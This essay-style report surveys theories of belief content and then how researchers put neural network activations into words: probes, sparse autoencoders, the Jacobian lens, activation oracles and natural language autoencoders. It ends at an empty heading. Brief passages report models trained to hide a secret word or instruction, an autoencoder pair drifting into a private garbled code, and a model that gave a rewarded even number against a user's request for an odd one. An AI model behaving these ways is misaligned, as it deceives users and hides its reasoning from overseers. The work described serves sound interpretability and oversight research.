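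- Contextualists hold that Alice's belief has one content, whatever anybody wants to know about her. The producer and the teacher make different claims about this belief with the same words, and their purposes determine which claims these are.
- Interpretivists hold that her belief has a content only relative to an interpreter. The producer and the teacher interpret her differently, and there is no further fact about what she believes.
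- Pluralists hold that her belief has several contents at once, none of which depends on an interpreter. The producer and the teacher are interested in different ones.

The interest-relativity claim is compatible with all three views, since it concerns only whether ascriptions are correct. But only interpretivists think purposes also help determine what Alice thinks.

### One belief, different reports

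In 1983 the philosopher Mark Richard described a case that suits contextualism. A man is talking on the phone to a woman called Anna. Across the street he sees a woman in a phone booth, with a runaway steamroller heading towards her. He waves to warn her but says nothing into the phone, because he doesn't realise she is the woman he is talking to. When we explain why he is waving, it seems right to say that he believes Anna is in danger, but when we explain why he hasn't warned the woman on the phone, it seems right to say that he doesn't believe this.

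Mark Crimmins and John Perry (1989) thought that such a man has two notions of Anna, where a notion is something in his head that he uses to keep track of a particular person or thing. Only the notion he formed by looking across the street is part of a belief about danger. Someone who reports his belief doesn't mention either notion, just as someone who says "It's raining" doesn't mention a place. Listeners in Warsaw work out from the situation that the speaker means Warsaw, and listeners to a belief report can similarly work out which notion the reporter is tacitly talking about. The two reports about Anna therefore don't contradict each other, and the man's beliefs have the same contents throughout.

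Richard's own theory, in *Propositional Attitudes* (1990), treats a belief report as a kind of translation. A report is true if its content sentence translates a sentence-like representation that the believer accepts, and the context supplies rules about which words can translate which parts. In the phone booth case, this works as follows:

1. The man has one representation of Anna from sight and another from the phone call. Both refer to Anna, so as far as reference goes, the name "Anna" can translate either.
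2. He accepts that the woman he sees is in danger, but not that the woman on the phone is.
3. When we are explaining why he waves, the context lets "Anna" translate the representation from sight. The report that he believes Anna is in danger is then true.
4. When we are explaining why he is silent on the phone, the context lets "Anna" translate only the representation from the phone call. The same report is then false.

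Like Stich, Richard combines the translation claim with the interest-relativity claim. But he always requires the reporter's words and the believer's representations to have the same reference, whereas Stich allows reference to count for very little.

A contextualist could say that Alice's "E" refers to energy because she learned the equation from people who use the letter for energy. Her belief then has the same content as a physicist's. The producer's report is true if she has any belief with this content. The teacher is denying that she has a belief with this content that involves a concept of energy she can calculate with.

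Stephen Schiffer objected in 1992 that ordinary speakers don't seem to be aware of referring to notions or to anything like them. This is a problem for Crimmins and Perry, who hold that notions are part of what speakers mean. It seems less serious for Richard, because a context could restrict which translations are acceptable without the speaker noticing.

### Content relative to an interpreter

Contextualists assume that something settles which content a belief has. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued against functionalism, a theory he had helped to invent, which holds that a belief is a state with a certain causal role. People who believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood have different evidence for it and different ideas about cats, and Putnam thought that no single causal role was common to all of them. We count them as sharing a belief because we discount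 the differences. Similarly, we say that Niels Bohr was thinking about electrons both in his early theory of the atom and after quantum mechanics had replaced it, although he had changed his mind about much of what electrons do. But we don't say that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, were really thinking about electrons. Putnam doubted that any formal rule could determine how much to discount, and thought that our interests affect the decision.

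An opponent can accept this as an account of how we compare beliefs and still think that Bohr's beliefs had definite contents before anyone compared them with ours. Putnam's argument leads to interpretivism only if there is no content apart from what interpreters assign when they compare beliefs.

Daniel Dennett made a more direct proposal in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and ask what move would be rational. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his view, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour in this way.

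Dennett uses a vending machine to illustrate how content depends on more than a machine's insides. The machine accepts American quarters and also Panamanian quarter-balboas, which are physically very similar. In New York, a quarter-balboa puts the machine into a state that misrepresents the coin as a quarter. But if someone takes the machine to Panama and uses it to collect quarter-balboas, the same state correctly represents a quarter-balboa. He thinks our own states get their contents in a similar way, except that natural selection takes the place of the machine's owner.

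If the producer treats Alice as believing that E = mc², he will predict her answer correctly, but a teacher who does the same will expect her to solve problems that she can't solve. Dennett's view implies that there is no deeper fact about whether she really has the belief. An interpretation's success in predicting what she does still depends on her, so the view is less subjective than it sounds. But no interpretation predicts perfectly, and our interests can affect which failures we overlook.

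### Egan's explanatory gloss

Frances Egan has developed an interpretivist account of the computational theories that psychologists and neuroscientists use. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) takes an example from David Marr's theory of vision. A mechanism early in the visual system receives the light intensity *I* at each point of the retinal image and computes

∇²(*G* ∗ *I*)

Here *G* ∗ *I* is the image after the mechanism has smoothed it by averaging each point with its neighbours, and ∇² measures how sharply the rate of change in brightness changes. The output switches between positive and negative where the brightness jumps.

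The mechanism's inputs and outputs stand for numbers, which Egan calls its mathematical content. The mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of the auditory system or if light behaved differently. In our surroundings, jumps in brightness often mark the edges of objects, so scientists say some of the states the mechanism produces represent edges. Egan calls this cognitive content. She thinks it belongs to a gloss, an informal description that connects the computational theory with what we wanted to explain, in this case how we see where things are.

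To show how a gloss depends on its readers, Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently and the same mechanism responds to shadows, which also helps the inhabitants see their surroundings. Someone writes a textbook for both planets, saying that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there now need an appendix to learn how the mechanism helps them see edges. Egan considers "edgedow" as scientifically respectable as "edge", only less useful on Earth.

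Frogs snap at any small dark thing that moves past, usually a fly. In a comment on her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan says a theorist might interpret the frog's internal state as meaning *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. The choice could depend on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

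Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that the book extends this approach to everyday beliefs by comparing belief reports with measurement. When we say that an object is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, but the object doesn't contain the number. Similarly, we use the sentence "It is raining" to pick out a complex of causes in someone's head that helps us predict what she does. We needn't suppose that anything in her head resembles a sentence, or that she has a special relation to something that means it is raining.

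Orlandi points out that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that the choice between two belief reports usually isn't. It is also unclear what would correspond to a change of scale. The frog case doesn't show that the frog's state has no content of its own, either. Even if we can't say exactly what the state represents, some answers are plainly worse than others, and the way the mechanism works in its environment rules them out. I think these are good objections to any claim that content depends on interests alone. Egan can agree that the facts rule out most interpretations, as long as more than one remains.

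Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan can't easily combine her realism about vehicles, the states that carry content, with her view of content. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they take it to represent, such as a feature of a stimulus. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a provisional interpretation can help scientists find a structure without being part of the finished theory. This is a good answer, because the steps that lead to a discovery are often not part of the result.

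Mathematical content may need more defence. *Deflating Mental Representation* also gives it a practical justification, and Egan sees little point in asking whether neurons really represent particular vectors. But *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that mathematical contents fail widely accepted requirements for theories of content, including that content be determinate. Without the word "content", Egan still has a mathematical description of how the mechanism's states cause one another, which may be all her theory needs.

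### Several contents in one state

Suppose the frog snaps at a lead pellet. A pluralist can say that its state correctly represents a small dark moving thing and incorrectly represents food, and that scientists choose only which of these facts to mention. Egan agrees that the frog's state correlates with flies, food and small dark things, but calls such correlates "objective determinants of content, not content itself", and thinks the frog has made a mistake only relative to a task we have chosen to explain.

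Correlations can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept them. A pluralist therefore needs to explain error without mentioning anyone's choice, and could do so by appealing to biological function. The frog's mechanism may have two functions, responding to small dark things and getting the frog fed, and when the object is a pellet it performs only the first. Egan has argued that even Nicholas Shea's realist theory contains a pragmatic element, because it relies partly on causal explanation. In *Replies to Reviewers*, Shea includes this among the most challenging points his critics have raised.

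Pluralism might imply that Alice's belief has one content because of how the people around her use "E", and a thinner one because of what she can do with the equation herself. The producer's report would then be correct about the first content, and the teacher's denial would be correct about the second. Pluralists of this sort include philosophers who say that Oscar and twin-Oscar share a narrow content but have beliefs with different truth conditions.

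### The regress objection

If content depends on interests, we can ask what interests depend on. John Searle distinguishes intrinsic features, which things have whatever anyone thinks of them, from observer-relative ones. The mass of a lump of metal is intrinsic, but its being a paperweight is observer-relative, because it depends on someone's using the lump or regarding it in a certain way. Searle concludes that the user's thoughts must themselves be intrinsic. This suggests an argument against interpretivism:

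1. Every mental state has its content only relative to some interpreter's interests.
2. An interest is itself a mental state with content. For example, the producer wants to know what Alice will answer.
3. So the producer's interest has its content only relative to some interpreter's interests, either his own or someone else's.
4. The same is true of those interests, so the series either never ends or goes round in a circle.
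5. If every state in a series gets its content from another state in the series, and the series never ends or goes round in a circle, none of them has any content.
6. But the producer does want to know what Alice will answer, so the first premise is false.

Contextualists and pluralists reject the first premise, so the argument doesn't affect them. Dennett can reject it too, at least if it requires an actual interpreter. On his view, the producer has his interest because the intentional stance would predict what he does, which could be true even if nobody ever took that stance towards him. Dennett still explains content in terms of interpretation, which only a thinker can do. His account may therefore be circular as a definition, but it doesn't need an endless series of actual interpreters.

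Egan answers differently in her 2014 paper. She thinks that intrinsic content, if there is any, is one of the things cognitive science should explain, and that a theory would explain nothing by assuming more of it. A commenter on her summary objected that scientists have already interpreted the frog when they describe it as catching prey. Egan replied that we can use content to describe what we want to explain without using it in the explanation. That seems right for a theory of vision. But the 2025 book covers all content, including the content of a scientist's own explanatory goals, so the argument is still a problem for the book.

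Egan's best reply may be to question the fifth step. The producer's interest could affect how he interprets Alice through its causal effects, for instance by leading him to pay attention to what she would say and ignore what she can calculate. A physical state can have these effects whether or not anyone has assigned it a content. Egan can use this reply because she thinks that vehicles are real and have causal powers. But content would then depend on causal facts about the interpreter as well as the thinker, which she may not welcome. Such facts are still objective, just as a car's speed is objective although it is relative to the road.

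In 1987 Searle also appealed to his own case, arguing against Quine that he knows he means rabbit by "rabbit", and not undetached rabbit part. But under Harman's schema, any English speaker can state that "rabbit" means rabbit, however many translation manuals fit the facts. Searle's certainty may therefore show only that he can use the word.

### Stich's case against content in science

In 1983 Stich concluded from his account of belief reports that a science of the mind should do without content as we ordinarily understand it. Such a science should classify mental states by whatever explains behaviour, in a way that doesn't depend on who is classifying them. Ordinary ascriptions of content are vague, depend on the context and compare the believer with the speaker. They also leave psychologists with little to say about people very different from themselves. By the end of her illness, perhaps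 no English sentence closely matched Mrs T's beliefs, although she may still have reasoned in the usual way.

Stich had already given another argument in 1978, based on Twin Earth. Oscar and twin-Oscar have beliefs with different contents, but Stich thought that psychologists should explain their behaviour in the same way, because psychological explanations should use only states that physical duplicates share.

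Stich proposed classifying brain states as a logician classifies formulas. Suppose one state, together with a second, regularly causes a third. We might label the first "if *p* then *q*", the second "*p*" and the third "*q*". The labels describe how the states interact, and we don't have to say what *p* is about. His version, which he called "fat syntax", also takes into account the stimuli that cause a state and the behaviour it leads to.

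This argument is about what belongs in scientific theories and doesn't show that there are no beliefs. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich separates the claim that beliefs will play no part in a mature science of behaviour from the stronger claim that they don't exist, and says it is far from clear how to get from the first to the second. Botanists' classification of plants, for example, has no category for weeds, but nobody concludes that weeds don't exist.

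### Fodor's defence of psychological laws

Fodor thought much more was at stake. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species. He wanted scientists to find states that can be true or false, that cause things, and that largely obey the generalisations we already rely on. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, tend to perform that action. Such a law mentions what people believe and want, and it can hold for people whose brains work quite differently.

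Fodor accepted that laws should treat physical duplicates alike, so he proposed that they mention narrow content. He defined this as a function from a thinker's context to an ordinary content. If *f* is the narrow content that Oscar and twin-Oscar express with "Water is wet", then

*f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet

*f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Critics complained that nobody could put a narrow content into words. Stich defended Fodor on this point in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay from the early 1990s that he reprinted in 2011. He suggested that we write "believes that [water is wet]" to describe everyone who believes that water is wet and all their physical duplicates.

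Stich's own objection was that narrow content groups together states that psychology should distinguish. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it. Stich would believe the same thing if a friend told him. His way of assigning narrow content gives both beliefs the same narrow content. But seeing or hearing the cat could also produce his belief but not hers, so a law about how perception causes beliefs would have to treat the two differently.

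This example also shows why Fodor wanted laws about content. If Keller and Stich both disliked cats, they would have had the same reason to leave the room, and we can explain this without knowing how either of them found out about the cat. A psychologist who used only fat syntax would have to describe the two cases separately or find some other way of grouping them. In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, Egan rejected Stich's claim that syntactic theories capture more generalisations than theories about content. Psychology probably needs fine distinctions for some purposes and coarse ones for others.

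### Egan's middle course and Stich's second thoughts

Egan agrees with Stich that the laws of a computational theory shouldn't mention everyday content. But she thinks scientists still need that content to show that their theory answers the question they began with, such as how we grasp a cup. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* disagrees with her, arguing that in some areas content is part of the explanation and not just a helpful description.

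By 1996 Stich was less confident, and he wrote that it was still an open question whether successful science could use content. Egan (2009) asked him to explain where he now stood. Stich answered in *Replies to Critics* that the content Egan finds in theories of vision differs from the everyday kind. Someone modelling Mrs T's visual system would describe its states in the same way before and after she lost her memory, because those states still tracked the same things around her. But whether we say she believes McKinley was assassinated depends on what else she remembers. So science could have a use for the content in theories of vision and not for the everyday kind.

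But Stich had another reason to change his mind. In 1983 he had assumed that all serious psychology would gradually become computational, and it hadn't. Psychologists who studied biased judgement, or how children come to understand other people's minds, constantly talked about beliefs and desires, and their fields were flourishing. He thought it possible but unlikely that they were using a technical notion that only looks like everyday content. If they weren't, he couldn't see how they managed so well with categories that are vague and depend on the observer. He hoped Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on how scientists use models might help explain this. He had also come to doubt his 1983 method, because a few philosophers' reactions to imaginary cases may be poor evidence of how most people ascribe beliefs.

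Stich's account of similarity suggests part of a solution to his puzzle, since purposes make little difference when two beliefs are alike in every respect. Many psychological experiments use adults who share the researchers' language and much of their background, so researchers with different purposes should usually agree about what the participants believe. They should disagree more when the subjects are very unlike them, as infants who can't yet speak may be. Egan had cited theories that credit infants with beliefs about how objects move, and Stich replied that this claim was "hardly uncontroversial". Researchers can also reduce the disagreement by deciding in advance what will count as having the belief, such as where a child looks for a hidden toy, but another laboratory may choose a different test and reach a different conclusion about the same child.

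## How the internal states of neural networks are put into words

Psychologists who ascribe beliefs to infants can rely only on the infants' behaviour. Researchers who study an artificial neural network can also record every number inside it, change any of those numbers and observe the effect on its behaviour. But they still have to describe in words what the numbers represent, and they have several quite different ways of doing so.

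### Activations, directions and features

A neural network transforms numbers in a series of steps called layers, using weights learned in training. A language model is a network trained to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the network multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

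An activation is the list of numbers at a particular layer and token. We can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. To measure how far it points in some direction, we multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activation (2, 1, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2. The activation (0, 3, 0) is a longer arrow, but it gives 0 in this direction.

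Early work on image networks suggested that single neurons stood for properties such as red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, single neurons often don't match single properties, so researchers now usually look for directions that do. Many accept the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can have more features than dimensions because the features' directions only have to be nearly at right angles to each other. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for what it stands for, such as positive sentiment. This confuses a vehicle, the direction, with its content, what the direction stands for. In this report, "feature" means the vehicle, and a feature's label is a claim about its content.

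### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone fits to a network's activations, usually a linear one, as in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). Researchers could make a probe for positive sentiment like this:

1. People label a large number of film reviews as positive or negative.
2. The network processes each review, and the researchers record an activation *h* near the end of it.
3. They choose a direction *w* and a number *b* so that 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for the positive reviews and close to 0 for the negative ones.
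4. They apply the formula to new reviews and count how often it agrees with the human labels.

Researchers use human language in the first step, before anyone has looked inside the network. They choose the word "positive", and other people decide which reviews it applies to. A probe can therefore detect only what someone has thought to look for.

A high score shows that the network's activations differ systematically between positive and negative reviews. It doesn't show that the network uses the difference, or that the difference concerns sentiment. If the positive reviews are also longer, the probe may be detecting length. This risk may grow with the size of the network. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between activations and the property a researcher is studying.

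### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without using any human labels. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. In a common version, it converts an activation *h* into a code *f* and then converts the code back into an approximation *ĥ*:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the lists *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

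‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries of the code at once, and λ sets how strongly. The code usually has far more entries than the activation has numbers, but only a few entries are above zero for any one activation. Each entry corresponds to a column of *W*₂, which is a direction, so the autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of a few directions.

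For the last word of "The dog barked at the postman", the result might be that features 412, 9,008 and 15,220 are active. Nothing so far says what feature 412 stands for. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training would go just as well if nobody could make sense of the directions. The labels come afterwards. Researchers used to write them by hand, until Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent version:

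1. The researchers sort documents into groups by how strongly they activate the feature, with a separate group for documents that don't activate it at all.
2. They take ten documents from different groups, cut each down to a snippet around the token where the feature is most active, and highlight the tokens that activate it noticeably.
3. A language model receives the snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words.
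4. The same language model receives the description and 50 documents, and predicts which group each document came from. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted groups and the real ones.

The label's English wording comes from the model that wrote it, which has only the texts and highlights as evidence. The model is in a similar position to Quine's linguist trying to translate "Gavagai".

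Tests of a feature's description vary in difficulty, depending on which texts they include that don't activate the feature. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes the description and another tests it on up to 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A harder version uses excerpts that don't activate the feature but activate another with a similar direction. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs but is labelled "animals". A model using that label might do well with random excerpts, since few mention animals, but it would wrongly mark excerpts about cats as activating the feature.

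In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical retrieval system, five medical experts also took the test. They read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of the 30 passages, including all 15 that did not activate the feature. But the researchers chose the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows that experts can use the best descriptions but is weak evidence about typical ones.

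### Scores that don't depend on the label

Automated scores have a more basic problem, which is that a scorer can do well without using the label. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model is given a label and a snippet with some tokens marked, and classifies the marked tokens as fitting the label or not. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 such tests of 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on the website Neuronpedia. The software cut the snippets so that the token with the strongest activation was nearly always in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, which is the average of its accuracy on active and inactive snippets, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that were given the labels scored 0.838.

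Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. With random marks on the inactive snippets, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and it no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. There is also little sign that the language models relied on the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, we can't learn much about a label from a score of 0.838 if a rule that never reads the label can score higher.

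Chen then removed this shortcut by cutting passages at random points, and had a commercial model called Jev use the labels to predict how active each feature would be at every token. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.331 over 49 features, and fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. This is good evidence that the labels carry information about their features, at least in one small and old network. But for a single feature, a correlation of 0.331 would account for only about 11% of the variation in its activity.

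Even a label that predicts perfectly may describe something that accompanies what the feature responds to. If every text about dogs in the sample also mentions owners, "dogs" and "pet owners" will get the same score. Bills and colleagues had already warned of this. One remedy is to test the feature on inputs that differ in exactly one attribute. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such pairs of images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. A feature that represents red wings should respond when a bird's wings change from black to red and the rest of the picture stays the same. They found that autoencoders with more features could do worse on this test.

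### Changing a feature

Researchers use pairs of images to test what activates a feature. To find out what the feature does, they change it and observe the network's output. The simplest way to change it is to add a multiple of the feature's direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably have had a different effect or none. The features came from a second network trained to imitate Claude, which weakens the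 evidence, but the changed answer came from Claude itself.

Chen cites work from 2023 in which labels that predicted a neuron's activity well could still fail to describe its causal role. For example, a feature might respond reliably to texts about Texas but have no effect on answers about Texas, perhaps because later layers use a different direction.

Pushing a network's internal state far enough in almost any direction will change what the network does, so researchers who intervene this way need to compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. Strong pushes can also make the output incoherent, and then it is unclear whether the network is in a state that would ever occur normally.

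### Words a network is disposed to produce

The Jacobian lens, another method from Anthropic, builds causal effects into the labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by calculating how a small change to an activation at a given layer would change the residual stream at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix *J* for the layer. If *W* is the fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens, then, apart from a rescaling step,

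scores = *WJh*

Each row of *WJ* is a direction that corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The "soccer" direction, for example, on average makes the network more likely to produce "soccer", now or later. The token itself serves as the label, so nobody has to write one. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce the word from effects specific to one text.

The researchers tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of its activations with an equal amount of the rugby component, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

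This result is not very surprising, since the researchers had defined the directions by their effects on the model's output. A more informative experiment started from concept directions found in another way. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the difference into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same size, did so in only 5%. So most of what distinguished the model's state just before it discussed soccer had little effect on whether it said "soccer".

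The lens detects what a network is ready to put into words, which is only some of the information the network uses. In another experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three places in the same passage. The model must have used some information about grammar both times.

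The basic lens also cannot label anything that takes more than one token to name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the readout to longer expressions and tests it by swapping activations between texts to see whether the ranking of candidate expressions changes accordingly.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A one-word label for an activation can be ambiguous. "Russian" could mean that the text is in Russian, that it is about Russia, or that it comes from someone the network treats as Russian. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in whole sentences.

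Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a network to answer questions about the original network's activations. They write a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" with placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they add an activation *v* from the original network to the copy's own activation *h*, after adjusting its size:

*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

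The copy learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the question is about instructions that the original network had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it is a yes-or-no question made from an existing set of labelled texts. In a third group, the copy has to give the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. The training therefore relies on human language in both the questions and the answers.

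In one test of the oracles, the researchers used 20 networks trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a network's internals. In another test, involving hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles were also often wrong, and they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of some oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

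An oracle may also answer correctly without describing how the network represents the text. An activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it, so the oracle could roughly reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on several standard tests, a language model given only the text did at least as well as methods that put activations into words.

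Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by training networks on invented biographies. They gave each network only "My name is Maria Silva", for example, and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. The text doesn't contain the answer, so any success above guessing must draw on what the network had learned. For the openly available networks, accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% without training the oracle. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 35%. The figures are low, but they suggest that oracles can sometimes do more than recover the text.

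### From activations to English and back

Oracles need examples with known answers, but natural language autoencoders do without them for most of their training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one copy of a network turns an activation *h* into a short English description *z*, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation *R*(*z*). Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² small. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair encodes the activation and reconstructs it from the code, which in this case is English prose.

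This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. This is a version of Lewis's complaint about Markerese, since the two copies were using a system of symbols that worked between them but was uninformative to a reader. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalised descriptions that strayed too far from the style of those summaries. The descriptions are therefore in human language mainly because of the summaries. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference, which suggests that the second copy relied on their meaning rather than on a code hidden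 in the wording.

The descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Removing true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the researchers found this difference too noisy to use for checking single statements.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. Some evidence supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Slava Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time but were worse than simple probes at classifying the same activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,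 Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that after early gains, further training made the descriptions less informative about a text's historical period and about how the network solved mathematical problems, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

Their other main finding is more encouraging. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore revealed something the model couldn't state when asked directly, although some of the gain could come from what the copy of the model that wrote the descriptions had learned in its extra training.

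Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description so that it mentioned a mouse and matching rhymes. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. In another case, the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.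 This is stronger evidence for the description than the rhyme is, because the edit didn't include the answer it produced.

### Translation, correlation and cause

All of these methods match a state of a network with an expression of the home language, so in a broad sense they are all forms of translation. Harman's standard for a good translation was similarity of use. The use of a concept includes what leads people to apply it and what they then infer or do. The methods differ in how much of that use they check.

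| Method | What it matches | What its usual score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A direction with a category chosen in advance | Correlation with human labels on new texts |
| Labelled sparse autoencoder | A direction with a description of the texts that activate it | Correlation between predicted and actual activity |
| Jacobian lens | A direction with a token of the network's vocabulary | Causal effect of swapping directions on the output |
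| Activation oracle | Activations with an answer to a question | Agreement with answers known from another source |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation with a paragraph | How well the paragraph allows someone to rebuild the activation |

A probe translates in the thinnest sense. The researcher starts with an English word and looks for a state that goes with it, like a linguist who wants to know only whether the islanders have a word for "rabbit". With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher starts with a state, called a feature, and looks for English that fits the occasions on which it occurs. Both methods measure only correlations. Researchers can also change a feature to see what effects it has, which are the other half of its use. A label that predicts both when a feature is active and what happens when someone changes it therefore has a much better claim to be a translation than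 one that predicts only when the feature is active.

The Jacobian lens measures which words an activation tends to make the network output, but not what caused the activation. It also translates activations into the network's own output vocabulary, so reading "soccer" as a label assumes that the network uses the word roughly as we do. This further assumption is reasonable for a model trained on human writing.

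The output of oracles and natural language autoencoders looks most like translation, because it consists of sentences a reader can understand immediately. But an oracle's accuracy on questions with known answers is only indirect evidence about its accuracy on a question nobody can answer. Scoring a natural language autoencoder is like having one person translate a Polish sentence into English and another translate it back. If the second translator recovers the original, the English preserved enough to identify it, but the two translators may share a mistake. Editing part of a description provides causal evidence about that part only.

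That evidence also does not show what kind of state was described. When Claude's answers changed after the edit from reward to penalty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have had the same effect on a representation of the instructions, or on a mere disposition towards certain outputs.

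## How far a network label depends on the interpreter's choices

Before researchers can argue about what kind of state a label describes, they have to choose how to divide a network's activity into units, which texts or images to look at when they interpret a unit, and what vocabulary to label it with. Different choices can produce different labels for the same network.

Two laboratories may label the same network state differently because they lack evidence, in which case another experiment would show that one of them is wrong. They may also have used different methods and both be right about what they measured, like two people who read a thermometer in the sun and in the shade. To support the claim that content depends on the interpreter's interests, the laboratories' different purposes would have to make both labels correct.

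### How many features there are

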